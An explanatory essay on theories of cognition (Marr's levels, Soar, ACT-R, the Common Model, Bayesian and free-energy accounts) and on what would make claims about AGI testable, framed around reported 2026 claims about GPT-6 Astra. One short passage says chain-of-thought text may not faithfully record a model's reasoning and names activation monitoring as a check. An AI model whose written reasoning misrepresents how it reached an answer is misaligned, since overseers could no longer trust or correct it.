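# Theories of Cognition and Testable Claims about Language Models and AGI

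## Theories of cognition, language models and AGI: the basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. People who use the term differ on how wide the range must be and what counts as a match. Cognitive science, the study of how minds work, has several candidates for a general theory of intelligence but has not agreed on any of them. The lack of an agreed theory began to matter publicly in September 2026, when two people with close knowledge of the technology and a commercial interest in it said that AGI was here.

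On 3 September OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch briefing, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*, quoting The Verge). He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era" and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Fried (2026), *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. A few days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that "AGI has arrived". Apart from congratulations, the post, as reproduced in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, contains only the number of Nvidia processors behind Astra, the number about to come online, and the remark that OpenAI had gone from ChatGPT to Astra in four years.

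*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Brockman came close to saying that none existed. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report from the briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

Could any theory of cognition settle a claim like Brockman's or Huang's? What form must such a claim take before anyone can test it?

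### Theories, frameworks, models and measures

People use the word "theory" for at least four different things, and a loaf of bread is enough to tell them apart.

A theory is a set of statements about what produces a phenomenon, and it implies predictions that could turn out false. For example, one theory is that yeast makes dough rise by feeding on sugar and giving off gas. If that is right, dough made with dead yeast should stay flat. If a baker kills the yeast in boiling water and the dough still rises, there is a problem with the theory.

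"Baking is chemistry" is a framework, a general vocabulary or principle within which people can build specific theories, and it makes few predictions by itself. It fits the yeast theory and a rival theory that steam alone makes bread rise equally well, so no loaf, whatever its height, is evidence for or against it. The framework is still worth keeping because people can use it to decide what sort of explanation to look for.

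Suppose the baker has recorded the kitchen temperature and rising time of every batch for ten years and fitted a curve to the records. The curve is a predictive model. It may predict tomorrow's rising time better than a biologist could, even though yeast appears nowhere in it. But it can't predict what will happen if the baker switches to baking soda, because the records don't include soda and the curve contains no mechanism from which to work out the answer.

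A ruler held against the loaf is a measure of its height. The claim that a taller loaf is better needs a separate argument.

The study of minds includes frameworks, theories, predictive models and measures. The idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the error is, in its most general form, a framework. A cognitive architecture is a runnable theory of a mind's fixed structures, such as its memories and learning rules. A language model fitted to records of human choices is a predictive model. An IQ test or an AI benchmark is a measure.

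Brockman and Huang had enough measures. AGI Society lists the results OpenAI reported for Astra, including 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a set of multi-step office workflows. Someone who considers mathematics the highest form of intelligence and someone who considers it a narrow specialism will interpret those two scores in opposite ways. Concluding from these results that Astra has general intelligence requires a statement of what general intelligence is and why these tasks reveal it, which more benchmarks of the same kind will not provide.

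### Marr's three levels

It is easy to mistake what a theory of cognition is about. David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, argued in his book *Vision* (1982) that to understand any device that processes information, one must answer questions at three levels. The first level is what the device computes and why, the second is what procedure it uses and what symbols the procedure works on, and the third is what hardware carries out the procedure.

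Marr illustrated this with a cash register. It computes addition because, in shopping, buying nothing should cost nothing and the order in which the goods reach the till should not change the bill. The procedure might be the one children learn at school, which adds decimal digits starting from the right-hand column and carries to the next. The hardware might be gears, transistors or a child with a pencil.

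The levels constrain one another only loosely. For example, two machines can return the right answer to every sum using different methods. The column machine adds digit by digit and carries, while the counting machine starts at one number and counts up by ones. To add 5,000 and 5,000, the column machine works through four columns and the counting machine takes 5,000 steps. Correct answers can't distinguish the two machines, but timing and mistakes can. A lost carry makes the total wrong by ten, a hundred or a thousand, while a slip in counting makes it wrong by one.

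A table machine stores every sum up to 999 + 999 and looks up the answers. It gives the same answers as the other two machines for numbers up to 999, but it has no answer for 1,000 + 1. Correct answers therefore do not even establish *what* a device computes, unless the test includes sums the device could not have stored.

We also can't tell which program a computer is running from its hardware alone. The same processor can run a payroll program or a chess program, and a perfect wiring diagram of the chip is the same in both cases.

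### How a language model is trained and run

A large language model starts as a neural network, an arithmetical formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, in which the calculation at each token can draw on all the earlier tokens.

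In the first stage, pre-training, the training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token. If a text goes on with "Paris" and the network had given "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69. Had it given 0.01, the penalty would be 4.6. Over a text of *N* tokens the program tries to lower the average

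L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where *xₜ* is the token at position *t*. It does this by nudging every weight in the direction that would have made the penalty a little smaller, and then repeating the step over trillions of tokens.

Many kinds of knowledge help a model predict the next token and so lower the penalty, including grammar and geography, though the formula mentions neither. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that the task is special because doing it well requires considerable knowledge of the world. Agüera y Arcas calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity.

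To produce text, software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the input and runs the network again. At this stage, the output is a plausible continuation of a document, which may not answer anyone's question. Developers therefore train the model further, usually first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, and a scoring procedure rates each one, which may involve using people's preferences, checking the final number or running the code. The training program then changes the weights so that text like the high-scoring attempts becomes more probable. In the announcement that The Tribune quotes, OpenAI attributes Astra to "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". According to Fried, OpenAI also told reporters that other models had, for the first time, played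 a significant role in supervising the training.

Astra still produces text token by token, but its weights also reflect which whole attempts scored well. The common remark that such a model "only predicts the next word" is therefore half right.

Much of that text is chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the text can hold partial results, as paper does for someone doing long division. It may not be an accurate record of how the network reached the answer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, mentioned both chain-of-thought monitoring and "activation monitoring" to reporters as ways to keep watch on models. Activation monitoring means reading the numbers inside the network while it runs, and it would add little if the written reasoning were already a complete record.

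A model's harness is the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions, and it can greatly affect how well the model performs. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that places a system in an unfamiliar game-like environment, without instructions, and scores whether it works out the rules and the goal. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains why Astra has two scores on it. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, uses a standard harness that discards the model's reasoning after every move, so that models from different companies compete on equal terms. Astra scored 62.7% with this harness and 99.9% with an adapter that keeps the reasoning from one move to the next. The lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with a competitor's model, but the higher one seems a fairer measure of what Astra can do when properly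 equipped, since a person who forgot each thought after acting on it would also play badly.

Anyone making a claim about AGI therefore has to specify whether it concerns the weights, the weights plus a harness, or something larger. Within days of the September statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society notes that an unreleased, more capable model produced the proof and that Astra only helped to formalise and verify it, so the result provides little evidence about Astra alone. The proof still awaits independent scrutiny. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any single model, in which case testing one model at a time could miss it.

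Marr's levels also show that two popular arguments are incomplete. Both draw a conclusion about a model's procedure, one from the goal of its training ("It was trained to predict words, so it cannot reason") and the other from its answers ("It solved the problem, so it reasons as we do"). Each needs an extra premise, and there is at least one reason to be wary of the second. Musser writes that people who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess, whereas Agüera y Arcas holds that language models have no clean separation between their linguistic and reasoning abilities. If Agüera y Arcas is right, a person and a model can give the same answer but reach it in quite different ways.

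### What "AGI" has meant

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could be used in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence. The phrase did not catch on. A few years later Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, suggested the same phrase to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as a book title, apparently without knowing of Gubrud's paper. The book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, came out in 2007.

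Goertzel and Legg emphasized the word "general". They wanted a name for systems that could handle many kinds of problems, including kinds their builders had not prepared them for, unlike programs that only played chess. They were not concerned with human-level ability, which Goertzel described to Musser as "an arbitrary point". Musser explains that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Because of this distinction, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig's 2023 claim that AGI had already arrived was not obviously absurd.

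OpenAI's Charter instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which ties the term to the labour market and requires independence. Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people who offer them. This criticism has some force in OpenAI's case, since the term once served as a trigger in its contract with Microsoft. Even so, the Charter's definition is more precise than most. News reports often define AGI more broadly. The Tribune, for example, describes it as AI that can match or surpass humans "across any intellectual task".

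Imagine a system called Clerk. It does every kind of desk work better than people do and without supervision, including kinds that nobody trained it on. It cannot control a robot. Its weights never change after release, so it cannot learn a craft through months of practice. In the country where it operates, desk work accounts for 60% of wages and 45% of working hours.

Whether Clerk is an AGI depends on the definition, even though every fact about Clerk is known by stipulation. Clerk is an AGI in Goertzel and Legg's sense because it is general. It fails Gubrud's definition because it can neither repair a pump in a factory nor lead a patrol. That definition also requires comparing the system's complexity with a brain's, and there is no agreed way to do this for a data centre. Clerk fails the "any intellectual task" definition too, because humans can learn at least one thing that it cannot.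 It meets the definition in OpenAI's Charter if "most" work is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by hours.

R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* records definitions that Brockman and Huang gave earlier in 2026. Brockman described AGI as a system that can do almost any intellectual task that involves using a computer, and he said OpenAI was "70 to 80%" of the way there. Clerk would easily meet his definition. Huang said that AGI already existed, taking it to mean an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. An AGI in Huang's sense could fall far short of the Charter's definition. When he announced in September that AGI had arrived, he did not say whether he had changed his definition.

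Standards for AGI also change as people get used to existing systems. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in 2026 that he would probably have called today's systems AGI if someone had shown them to him seven years earlier, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. He now thinks they lack the ability to learn from experience and to produce real breakthroughs.

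Some researchers would not accept any list of finished tasks as proof of intelligence, because their criterion is how a system acquires its abilities. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, sees intelligence as the ability to solve new problems without prior training. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human and would have read far less. Even if Clerk did all the world's desk work, Bach could still deny that it was intelligent. To change his mind, someone would have to show him how much Clerk had read and how much computing it had needed to do that work.

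## Cognitive architectures as unified theories of the human mind

By 1973 cognitive psychologists had plenty of good experiments but no way to combine their results. Allen Newell, a pioneer of both AI and cognitive psychology, made this complaint as the discussant at a symposium, in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (Newell, 1973). He admired nearly all the papers he discussed. But in a few minutes he had listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, each with its own series of follow-up experiments. He also listed 24 either/or questions that drove the research but never seemed to be resolved, such as whether people search memory one item at a time or all at once.

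For example, when people hear different items in each ear at once, they find it easier to report one ear's whole list and then the other's than to report the items in pairs. Researchers had written hundreds of papers on whether this was because attention takes time to switch between ears. Just before the symposium, a new article attributed the effect to how long each item had been in memory, and Newell was confident that it would not settle the question either.

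He thought the problem was that people can do the same task by different methods. Suppose ten people each learn a word pair all at once, but on different trials. Their average score rises gradually, even though none of them learned gradually. Psychologists had theories of memory stores but no theory of the control structure, the part of the mind that determines which operation comes next. Without one, someone can always propose another method that would have produced the same data.

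Newell suggested three remedies. Psychologists could build complete models that perform the experimental task, explain everything about one complex task such as chess, or write a single program that reads the instructions for many small tasks and does them all. His 1990 book, *Unified Theories of Cognition*, proposed one fixed set of mechanisms for problem solving, memory, learning, perception, movement and language. Anderson, Bothell and colleagues (2004) quote his reason, "It is one mind that minds them all," in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*.

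Herbert Simon, Newell's long-time collaborator, disagreed. He preferred to write separate programs for particular tasks and look for general principles by comparing them, and he replied a few years later that there was a way to win at twenty questions. His work on chess with William Chase illustrates the disagreement. They proposed that masters take in a board by recognising many familiar patterns of pieces. Newell accepted this but pointed out that it did not yet explain why masters *play* better, and he wanted a program that used the patterns to choose moves. A small theory like Chase and Simon's is easier to test because the test depends on fewer assumptions. But several small theories can each fit their own task and contradict one another without anyone noticing.

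### One cycle of Soar

Newell's candidate for a unified theory was Soar, a cognitive architecture that he developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom from the early 1980s. According to the Soar manual, its founding hypothesis is that all deliberate, goal-directed behaviour consists of selecting operators and applying them to a state. A state represents the current situation, and an operator is anything that changes the state, such as adding two numbers, recalling a fact or driving a robot forward.

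*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) illustrates the cycle with a robot that has to pick up an object. First, Soar copies the robot's sensor data into working memory, which holds whatever the robot is currently dealing with. Then every rule whose conditions match working memory fires, many of them at once. One rule checks whether the object is close enough to grasp, within eight inches. It isn't, so another rule proposes moving forward, provided that the robot is lined up with the object and nothing is in the way. Other rules rate the proposals, and might rank moving forward above turning. When no more rules fire, a fixed procedure uses the ratings to select one of the proposed operators. The rules for carrying out that operator then fire. One of them writes a "move forward" command, Soar sends it to the motors, and the cycle starts again.

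Now suppose the robot must reach another room and has no rule for choosing between two doors. In Soar, this is an impasse. Soar opens a substate, a separate workspace for the problem of choosing a door, and runs the same cycle there. The robot might simulate going through each door, compare how close each would bring it to its destination, and pass a preference back to the original state. Soar can therefore plan without a separate planning module. It also opens a substate if no rule proposes an operator, or if it selects an operator such as "fetch" that no rule can carry out directly.

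When a substate produces a result, Soar traces which facts in the original situation the result depended on. It then stores a new rule with those facts as its conditions, a process called chunking. The next time the robot faces the same doors, the new rule fires and the robot goes straight through the correct one.

Soar also has a semantic memory for facts and an episodic memory, which stores a snapshot of the situation after every decision. Laird describes an agent told to imagine the word "WOW", turn it upside down, and say when it last saw the sister of the person the new word names. The agent uses the same decision cycle to parse the instruction, rotate the image until it reads "MOM", look up who its mother's sister is, and search its episodic memory for their last meeting.

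Chunking is flawed as a theory of human learning because Soar learns a rule from a single success, whereas people usually need practice. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, reports that to model human skill learning closely, researchers had to modify Soar so that it learns a rule several times before using it. Most work on Soar now aims to build capable artificial agents, for which learning from a single success is an advantage.

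### One cycle of ACT-R

ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational) is mainly the work of the psychologist John Anderson, and its chief purpose is to model human cognition. It has modules for seeing, moving the hands, remembering facts and keeping track of goals. Each module has a buffer that holds a single item of knowledge. ACT-R researchers call this item a chunk, whereas chunking in Soar means learning a rule. A central system of rules has access only to the buffers. Anderson and colleagues compare this with everyday experience, in which we are aware at any moment of the object we are attending to and the fact we have just recalled, not of everything in view or in memory.

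Suppose the goal buffer holds "3 + 4 = ?". ACT-R finds the rules whose conditions match the buffers and fires one, favouring rules that have led to reward. That rule sends memory a request for a fact about adding 3 and 4. This cycle of matching and firing takes about 50 milliseconds. The memory module then searches many facts in parallel but can put only one in its buffer. When "3 + 4 = 7" arrives there, a second rule matches it and sends the hand module a command to press the 7 key.

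Soar fires many rules at once to support one operator, while ACT-R fires one rule per cycle. ACT-R's restriction matters when people do two things at once. Eric Schumacher and colleagues had people press a key to show where a mark appeared and say whether a tone was low, middle or high. Separately, the key press took 279 milliseconds and the spoken answer took 445. When the mark and the tone came together, people were hardly any slower, at 283 and 456 milliseconds.

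This result appears to conflict with the claim that the mind can fire only one rule at a time, but an ACT-R model of the experiment by Anderson and Michael Byrne predicts a very small delay, as in the data. In the model, hearing the tone takes longer than seeing the mark, so the two tasks need the central rules at different moments and seldom interfere with each other. Anderson and Byrne built the model after the experiment, so its success shows that a one-rule-at-a-time mind *could* behave this way. A stricter test would time the signals so that both tasks need a rule at the same moment, in which case one task should have to wait.

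### How ACT-R predicts remembering

ACT-R also yields numbers for how likely a person is to recall a fact and how long recall will take. Every fact has a base-level activation, which depends on how often and how recently the person has met it:

B = ln(Σ tⱼ^(−d))

Here *tⱼ* is the time in seconds since the *j*th encounter, and *d* is the rate of decay, usually 0.5. Each encounter leaves a trace that fades quickly at first and then more slowly. With *d* = 0.5, a trace has a strength of 1 after one second, 0.5 after four seconds and 0.1 after a hundred. The formula adds up the strengths of the traces and takes the logarithm of the sum.

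Anderson and Lael Schooler gave a reason for this shape in 1991. They studied how often things recur in the world, such as words in newspaper headlines, and found that the odds of a word appearing again fall in much the same way as the time since its last appearance grows. A memory that follows the formula therefore keeps the information a person will probably need easy to recall.

If you met a fact 1, 10 and 100 seconds ago, the traces are 1, 0.316 and 0.1. They add up to 1.416, so B is about 0.35. After another 100 seconds without meeting the fact, the encounters are 101, 110 and 200 seconds old. The traces then add up to 0.266, so B is about −1.33.

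What you are doing at the time matters too. Total activation is

A = B + Σ WⱼSⱼ,

where *Wⱼ* is the attention on item *j* of the current goal and *Sⱼ* is the strength of the link from that item to the fact. Someone canoeing down a river will more readily think of the side of the river on hearing "bank", because "river" passes activation along the link.

The probability of recall and the time it takes are then

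P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A − τ)/s)) and T = F e^(−A).

The threshold *τ* is the activation a fact needs for recall, *s* sets the amount of random noise, and *F* converts activation into seconds. Without context, A equals B. If *τ* is −1 and *s* is 0.4, the probability of recall is about 0.97 just after the third encounter and 0.31 after another 100 seconds.

If *F* is one second, recall at an activation of 0.35 takes about 0.7 seconds. A fact right at the threshold takes about 2.7 seconds, the longest a successful recall can take with these settings. When the fact's activation has fallen to −1.33, you recall it only if noise raises it above the threshold.

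Anderson, Reder and Lebiere, in *Working Memory* (1996), used the context term to explain why people have trouble holding things in mind while they think. Their subjects memorised a string of digits, solved an equation and then recalled the digits. Making either task harder hurt performance on both, and most mistakes came from retrieving the wrong item. ACT-R fits these results if total attention is fixed. With more to hold in mind, each item gets a smaller *W*, so the right memory stands out less from other memories.

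### The Common Model and its test on brain scans

In 2017 Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere, a co-developer of ACT-R, described what Soar, ACT-R and a third architecture, Sigma, have in common. Their Common Model of Cognition has five parts: perception, movement, working memory, procedural memory for skills, and declarative memory for facts and experiences. Laird explains that the parts run independently and exchange information only through working memory, apart from a direct link between perception and movement. Procedural memory selects one action per cycle, and each cycle takes about 50 milliseconds. The model has no separate module for language or planning, because these are supposed to emerge from long sequences of cycles.

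Researchers can look for the pattern of connections in a brain. In 2021 Andrea Stocco and colleagues did so using functional MRI scans of 200 people from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain data. The people had done seven tasks, including a gambling game and a test of working memory. Stocco's team matched each part of the Common Model with a brain region and turned the links between parts into equations for how activity in one region should affect activity in another.

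They then fitted six rival wiring patterns to the same scans. Three were hierarchies, in which regions form a chain of levels, and three were hub-and-spoke designs, in which one region connects to all the others. They compared the models using a Bayesian score, which rewards a good fit and penalises needless complexity. The Common Model scored best by a wide margin on every task and on all tasks combined.

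This is the best evidence that the Common Model describes something about brains and not only about a family of programs, but it tests only part of the theory. The scanner took a picture roughly every 0.7 seconds, far too slowly to detect a 50-millisecond cycle. A theory with the same connections but no symbols or rules inside the parts would have passed the same test equally well. The study also compared only seven candidates, and Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom co-wrote it, so a replication by people who favour another architecture would be valuable.

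### The Newell Test

A theory could fit brain scans and still leave out most of what minds do. Newell had drawn up lists of what a human mind must be able to do, and in 2003 Anderson and Lebiere condensed them into twelve criteria, which they called the Newell Test. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, go through them one by one. According to the test, a theory of the mind should explain how a system can:

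1. behave as an almost arbitrary function of its environment, which means learning to do nearly anything;
2. operate in real time;
3. behave rationally, in ways that serve its goals;
4. use vast amounts of knowledge about its environment;
5. cope with errors and the unexpected;
6. integrate diverse knowledge;
7. use natural language;
8. have self-awareness and a sense of self;
9. learn from its environment;
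10. acquire abilities through development;
11. arise through evolution;
12. run on a brain.

Anderson and Lebiere graded ACT-R and classical connectionism (the neural-network theories of the 1980s). They found connectionism strong on language and child development, where its supporters had worked hardest, and attributed its weaknesses to the lack of a symbolic level, where a mind could combine pieces of knowledge by explicit rules. ACT-R did well where its rules and activation equations worked together, and poorly on criteria that its researchers had not yet studied intensively.

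They were grading their own theory. Researchers also have no agreed way to weigh the twelve criteria against each other, so the test is better for finding what a theory neglects than for choosing the best theory. Soar, for example, would probably do well on learning and on combining knowledge, but it would score low on whether it can run on a brain, since Laird makes no commitment to any particular implementation, neural or otherwise. More recently, Orr and colleagues used the criteria to criticise Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices.

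### Four reasons for caution

In most ACT-R and Soar models, a researcher writes the rules and many of the facts. When a model of algebra solves an equation, its success therefore depends partly on knowledge the researcher supplied. Laird notes that Soar's semantic memory can be loaded with facts from existing databases, or the agent can store facts deliberately, but Soar has no automatic way of learning them. We can therefore learn more from these models about how a mind might use knowledge than about how it acquires it.

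The equations also contain numbers that a modeller can adjust. In the example above, the probability of recall after the delay was 0.31, but lowering the threshold from −1 to −1.5 raises it to 0.61. A modeller who sees 61% recall in the data can therefore match it without learning anything new about memory. Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler argued in 2000 that a good fit is weak support for a psychological theory unless we know which results the theory could not have fitted.

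One answer is to estimate a model's parameters from data other than the data it is meant to predict. Donald Dansereau's 1969 model for predicting how people solve multiplication problems like 17 × 638 in their heads had six or more adjustable time parameters. He estimated each from a separate small experiment before turning to the multiplication data. Newell held this up as an example.

Another answer is that some results remain impossible whatever the settings. As long as *d* is above zero and the context stays the same, a fact that nobody mentions again can only become harder to recall. Orr and colleagues similarly say that no serious theory of cognition allows episodic memories to become more available as time passes, or long lists of words to be remembered better than short ones. These are real predictions, but many of them would hold on almost any theory of memory, so they give little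 support to ACT-R in particular.

The architectures are also less unified in use than Newell hoped. ACT-R researchers typically write a new model for each experiment, and according to Laird many ACT-R agents have extra modules for the task at hand. The underlying mechanisms stay the same across models, which is useful because a mechanism that works in fifty models is harder to adjust at will than one that works in a single model. But this is still far from a single program that reads the instructions and performs every task.

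Agreement among architectures is weaker evidence for the Common Model than it seems, because groups that start from similar ideas tend to reach similar conclusions. Anderson and colleagues took their case for an integrated theory from Newell. Laird and Rosenbloom built Soar with Newell, and Rosenbloom later developed Sigma. The Common Model would be more convincing if researchers with quite different starting points had arrived at the same five parts.

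### Has cognitive science come together?

Most researchers who study the mind work outside this community. In 2019 Rafael Núñez and colleagues examined whether cognitive science had become the unified field its founders intended. They used four indicators, two from publication and citation records and two from how universities organise the subject. All four supported their conclusion that the field had failed to become a coherent discipline. Psychology had largely absorbed its journals, and universities did not agree on what a student of cognitive science should learn.

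The replies mostly disputed how much this matters. Dedre Gentner, a cognitive scientist, argued that the field is pluralistic and should be, since different disciplines can catch what others miss. Robert Goldstone, also a cognitive scientist, conceded that cognitive science lacks a core of uncontested assumptions and that psychology might absorb it. But he thought cognitive science had still succeeded by connecting fields that would otherwise have ignored one another.

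Both sides can be right. Citation counts and course lists are poor guides to whether a theory is true, and a field with a single curriculum could still agree on a false theory. But Gentner and Goldstone defended a field with many theories and did not claim that it had settled on one. Anyone judging an AI system against a theory of cognition therefore has to choose which one to use, and many cognitive scientists will probably reject the choice.

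### When a language model lacks a part

In ACT-R, the activation of a memory fades over time. If we stop a language model in the middle of a sentence and restart it an hour later with the same text, it will compute the same probabilities for the next token, because its input doesn't include how much time has passed. So the bare model does not have ACT-R's memory mechanism. This difference gives us a reason to expect the model's forgetting to follow a different pattern from human forgetting.

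ACT-R is a theory of how people perform cognitive tasks. A language model without ACT-R's components might perform the same tasks another way, just as a machine that adds by counting gets the right sum without carrying digits. Evidence from human brains and reaction times can't rule this out, so the missing components don't show that the model has a worse memory or can't think.

Telling whether a part is missing can also be hard. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review that compares the older architectures with agents built on language models, describes how Soar registers a missing or tied choice as an explicit impasse. The software that runs a language model has no such mechanism and picks a token even when the probabilities are nearly equal. Yet training may have taught the model to write "I'm not sure" at that point and work through the options, which would serve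 much the same purpose. Whether it does so reliably needs to be tested by experiment, and can't be inferred from the lack of an explicit impasse mechanism in the design. The same applies to global workspace theory, which holds that the mind broadcasts selected information to many specialised processes.

The sceptic has a better case on learning. In the Common Model, procedural and declarative memory keep learning while the system is in use. The weights of a released language model normally stay fixed, so solving a difficult problem once will not make it easier for the model to solve again. This prediction applies only to the weights, and it could fail if a harness saves notes and feeds them back to the model.

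Engineers can also use an architecture to supply the missing part. *CogRec* (2025) describes a recommendation system that joins a language model to Soar. When Soar reaches an impasse, it queries the language model, and chunking turns the answer into a permanent rule. The combined system can learn in use, which neither the frozen model nor a Soar agent without the relevant knowledge could do alone. But according to Laird, chunking requires that the same reasoning always give the same result. A language model that samples its tokens randomly can give different answers to the same question, and if Soar receives a bad one, it will keep the bad rule.

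## Mathematical theories of intelligence in general

ACT-R and Soar describe how people think, so they can't be used to judge a machine that solves problems differently. Some researchers have looked instead for mathematics that would hold for any mind, whether a person's, an octopus's or a program's. Most of them work at the first of Marr's levels. They write down the problem a mind has to solve, derive the best solution, and compare real minds with it.

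A mathematical theory of intelligence in general would be very useful for deciding whether a new machine is intelligent. But a theory that applies to every possible mind might also be consistent with every possible behaviour, and then nothing a machine did could be evidence for or against the theory.

### Bayesian and resource-rational accounts

Suppose you meet a man of 18 and have to guess how old he will be when he dies. A Bayesian model of your guess needs a goal, such as keeping the error small, and a prior, which is what you believed about lifespans before you learned his age. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the evidence:

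p(h | d) = p(d | h) p(h) / p(d)

The left-hand side is the probability of a hypothesis *h* (he will die at 80) given the data *d* (he has reached 18). On the right, p(h) is the prior probability of the hypothesis, and p(d | h) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true.

Most people in rich countries die in their seventies or later, so the best guess of a man's age at death is nearly the same whether he is 18 or 40. Most films earn little and a few earn enormous sums, and with that prior the best guess for a film's total is a fixed multiple of what it has earned so far. Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people questions like these in 2006. They took the priors from real records, so they could not adjust them to suit the answers. The median guess followed the predicted pattern for most questions, though people overestimated how long pharaohs reigned.

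This doesn't show that anyone carries out the Bayesian calculation. Michael Mozer and colleagues pointed out in 2008 that the group's median guess would be much the same if each person remembered only a couple of cases and guessed from those. Newell's complaint about averages also applies here.

Exact Bayesian calculation is far too slow for most decisions. Resource-rational accounts therefore predict that a mind will use whichever procedure has the highest expected reward minus a penalty for the processing it requires.

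A shopper choosing between two queues can recall earlier visits one at a time, and each memory favours the faster queue with probability 0.7. The shopper goes with the majority. One memory gives a 70% chance of choosing correctly, three give 78% and five give 84%. If the right choice is worth 1 point and each memory recalled subtracts 0.05, the net values are 0.65, 0.63 and 0.59, so the shopper should act on the first memory. If each memory subtracts only 0.02, five is the best number. The model predicts how many more mistakes people will make when they are in a hurry.

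Critics object that a modeller who can choose the goal, the prior and the cost function can make almost any behaviour look optimal. For example, moving stripes often look slower when their contrast is low. In 2002 Yair Weiss and colleagues explained this by a prior that things tend to move slowly, which influences perception more at low contrast. Fast-moving stripes can look faster at low contrast, but a modeller can explain that too by changing the assumptions about noise in the visual system.

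Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued in 2011 that many Bayesian models were built without measuring the environment that was supposed to justify the prior or describing a mechanism. A year later, Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis called such explanations "just-so stories" and said that supporters seldom tested them against non-Bayesian alternatives. Griffiths and colleagues replied that Bayesian statistics is a framework, that experiments test the particular models built with it, and that few of its users think humans are optimal at everything.

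The reply works for the lifespan study, where the prior came from public records, but not when a modeller infers the prior from the same behaviour it is supposed to explain.

Researchers can also apply the method to language models, whose training goal they know exactly. In 2023 Thomas McCoy, Griffiths and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability ought not to matter. They asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher, and it succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden words formed a probable sequence and 13% of the time when they did not. GPT-4 is now old, and models with more reinforcement learning may show a smaller gap, but this was a specific prediction about a particular system that the test could have refuted.

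### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed something much broader. According to his free energy principle, any system that keeps itself in existence in a changing environment behaves as if it were minimising a quantity called variational free energy:

F = KL[q(s) || p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

Here *o* is what the system observes, *s* is the hidden cause of the observation, *p* is the system's model of the world, and *q* is its current belief about the cause. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *q* is from the belief Bayes' rule would give. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The second term, the surprise, is large when the observation has a low probability under the model.

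Suppose you hear a crash in the kitchen at night. Before the crash, you thought the probability of a cat in the kitchen was 0.9 and of a burglar 0.1. A cat causes a crash with probability 0.2 and a burglar with probability 0.6, so the probability of a crash was 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the surprise is −ln 0.24, or 1.43. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a cat is now 0.75. If you put it at 0.5 instead, the first term of F is 0.14 and F is 1.57. Changing your estimate to 0.75 reduces the first term to 0 and F to 1.43.

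Changing your beliefs can't lower it further, because the crash has already happened. But you can act by shutting the cat out of the kitchen. Your nights will then be quieter, and your model predicts quiet nights. The principle covers both perception and action, which explains much of its appeal.

The system minimises F because it usually can't calculate the surprise directly, which would require adding up probabilities over every possible cause of the observation. It can calculate F from its belief and its model alone. Since the first term is never negative, F is never smaller than the surprise, so lowering F lowers the upper limit on surprise.

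*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) repeats the well-known objection that if creatures avoid surprise, they should all find a dark room and stay there. Friston and two colleagues answered in 2012 that surprise depends on the creature's model. Evolution has given humans a model in which they eat, move about and see daylight, so a long stay in a dark room would be very surprising to them.

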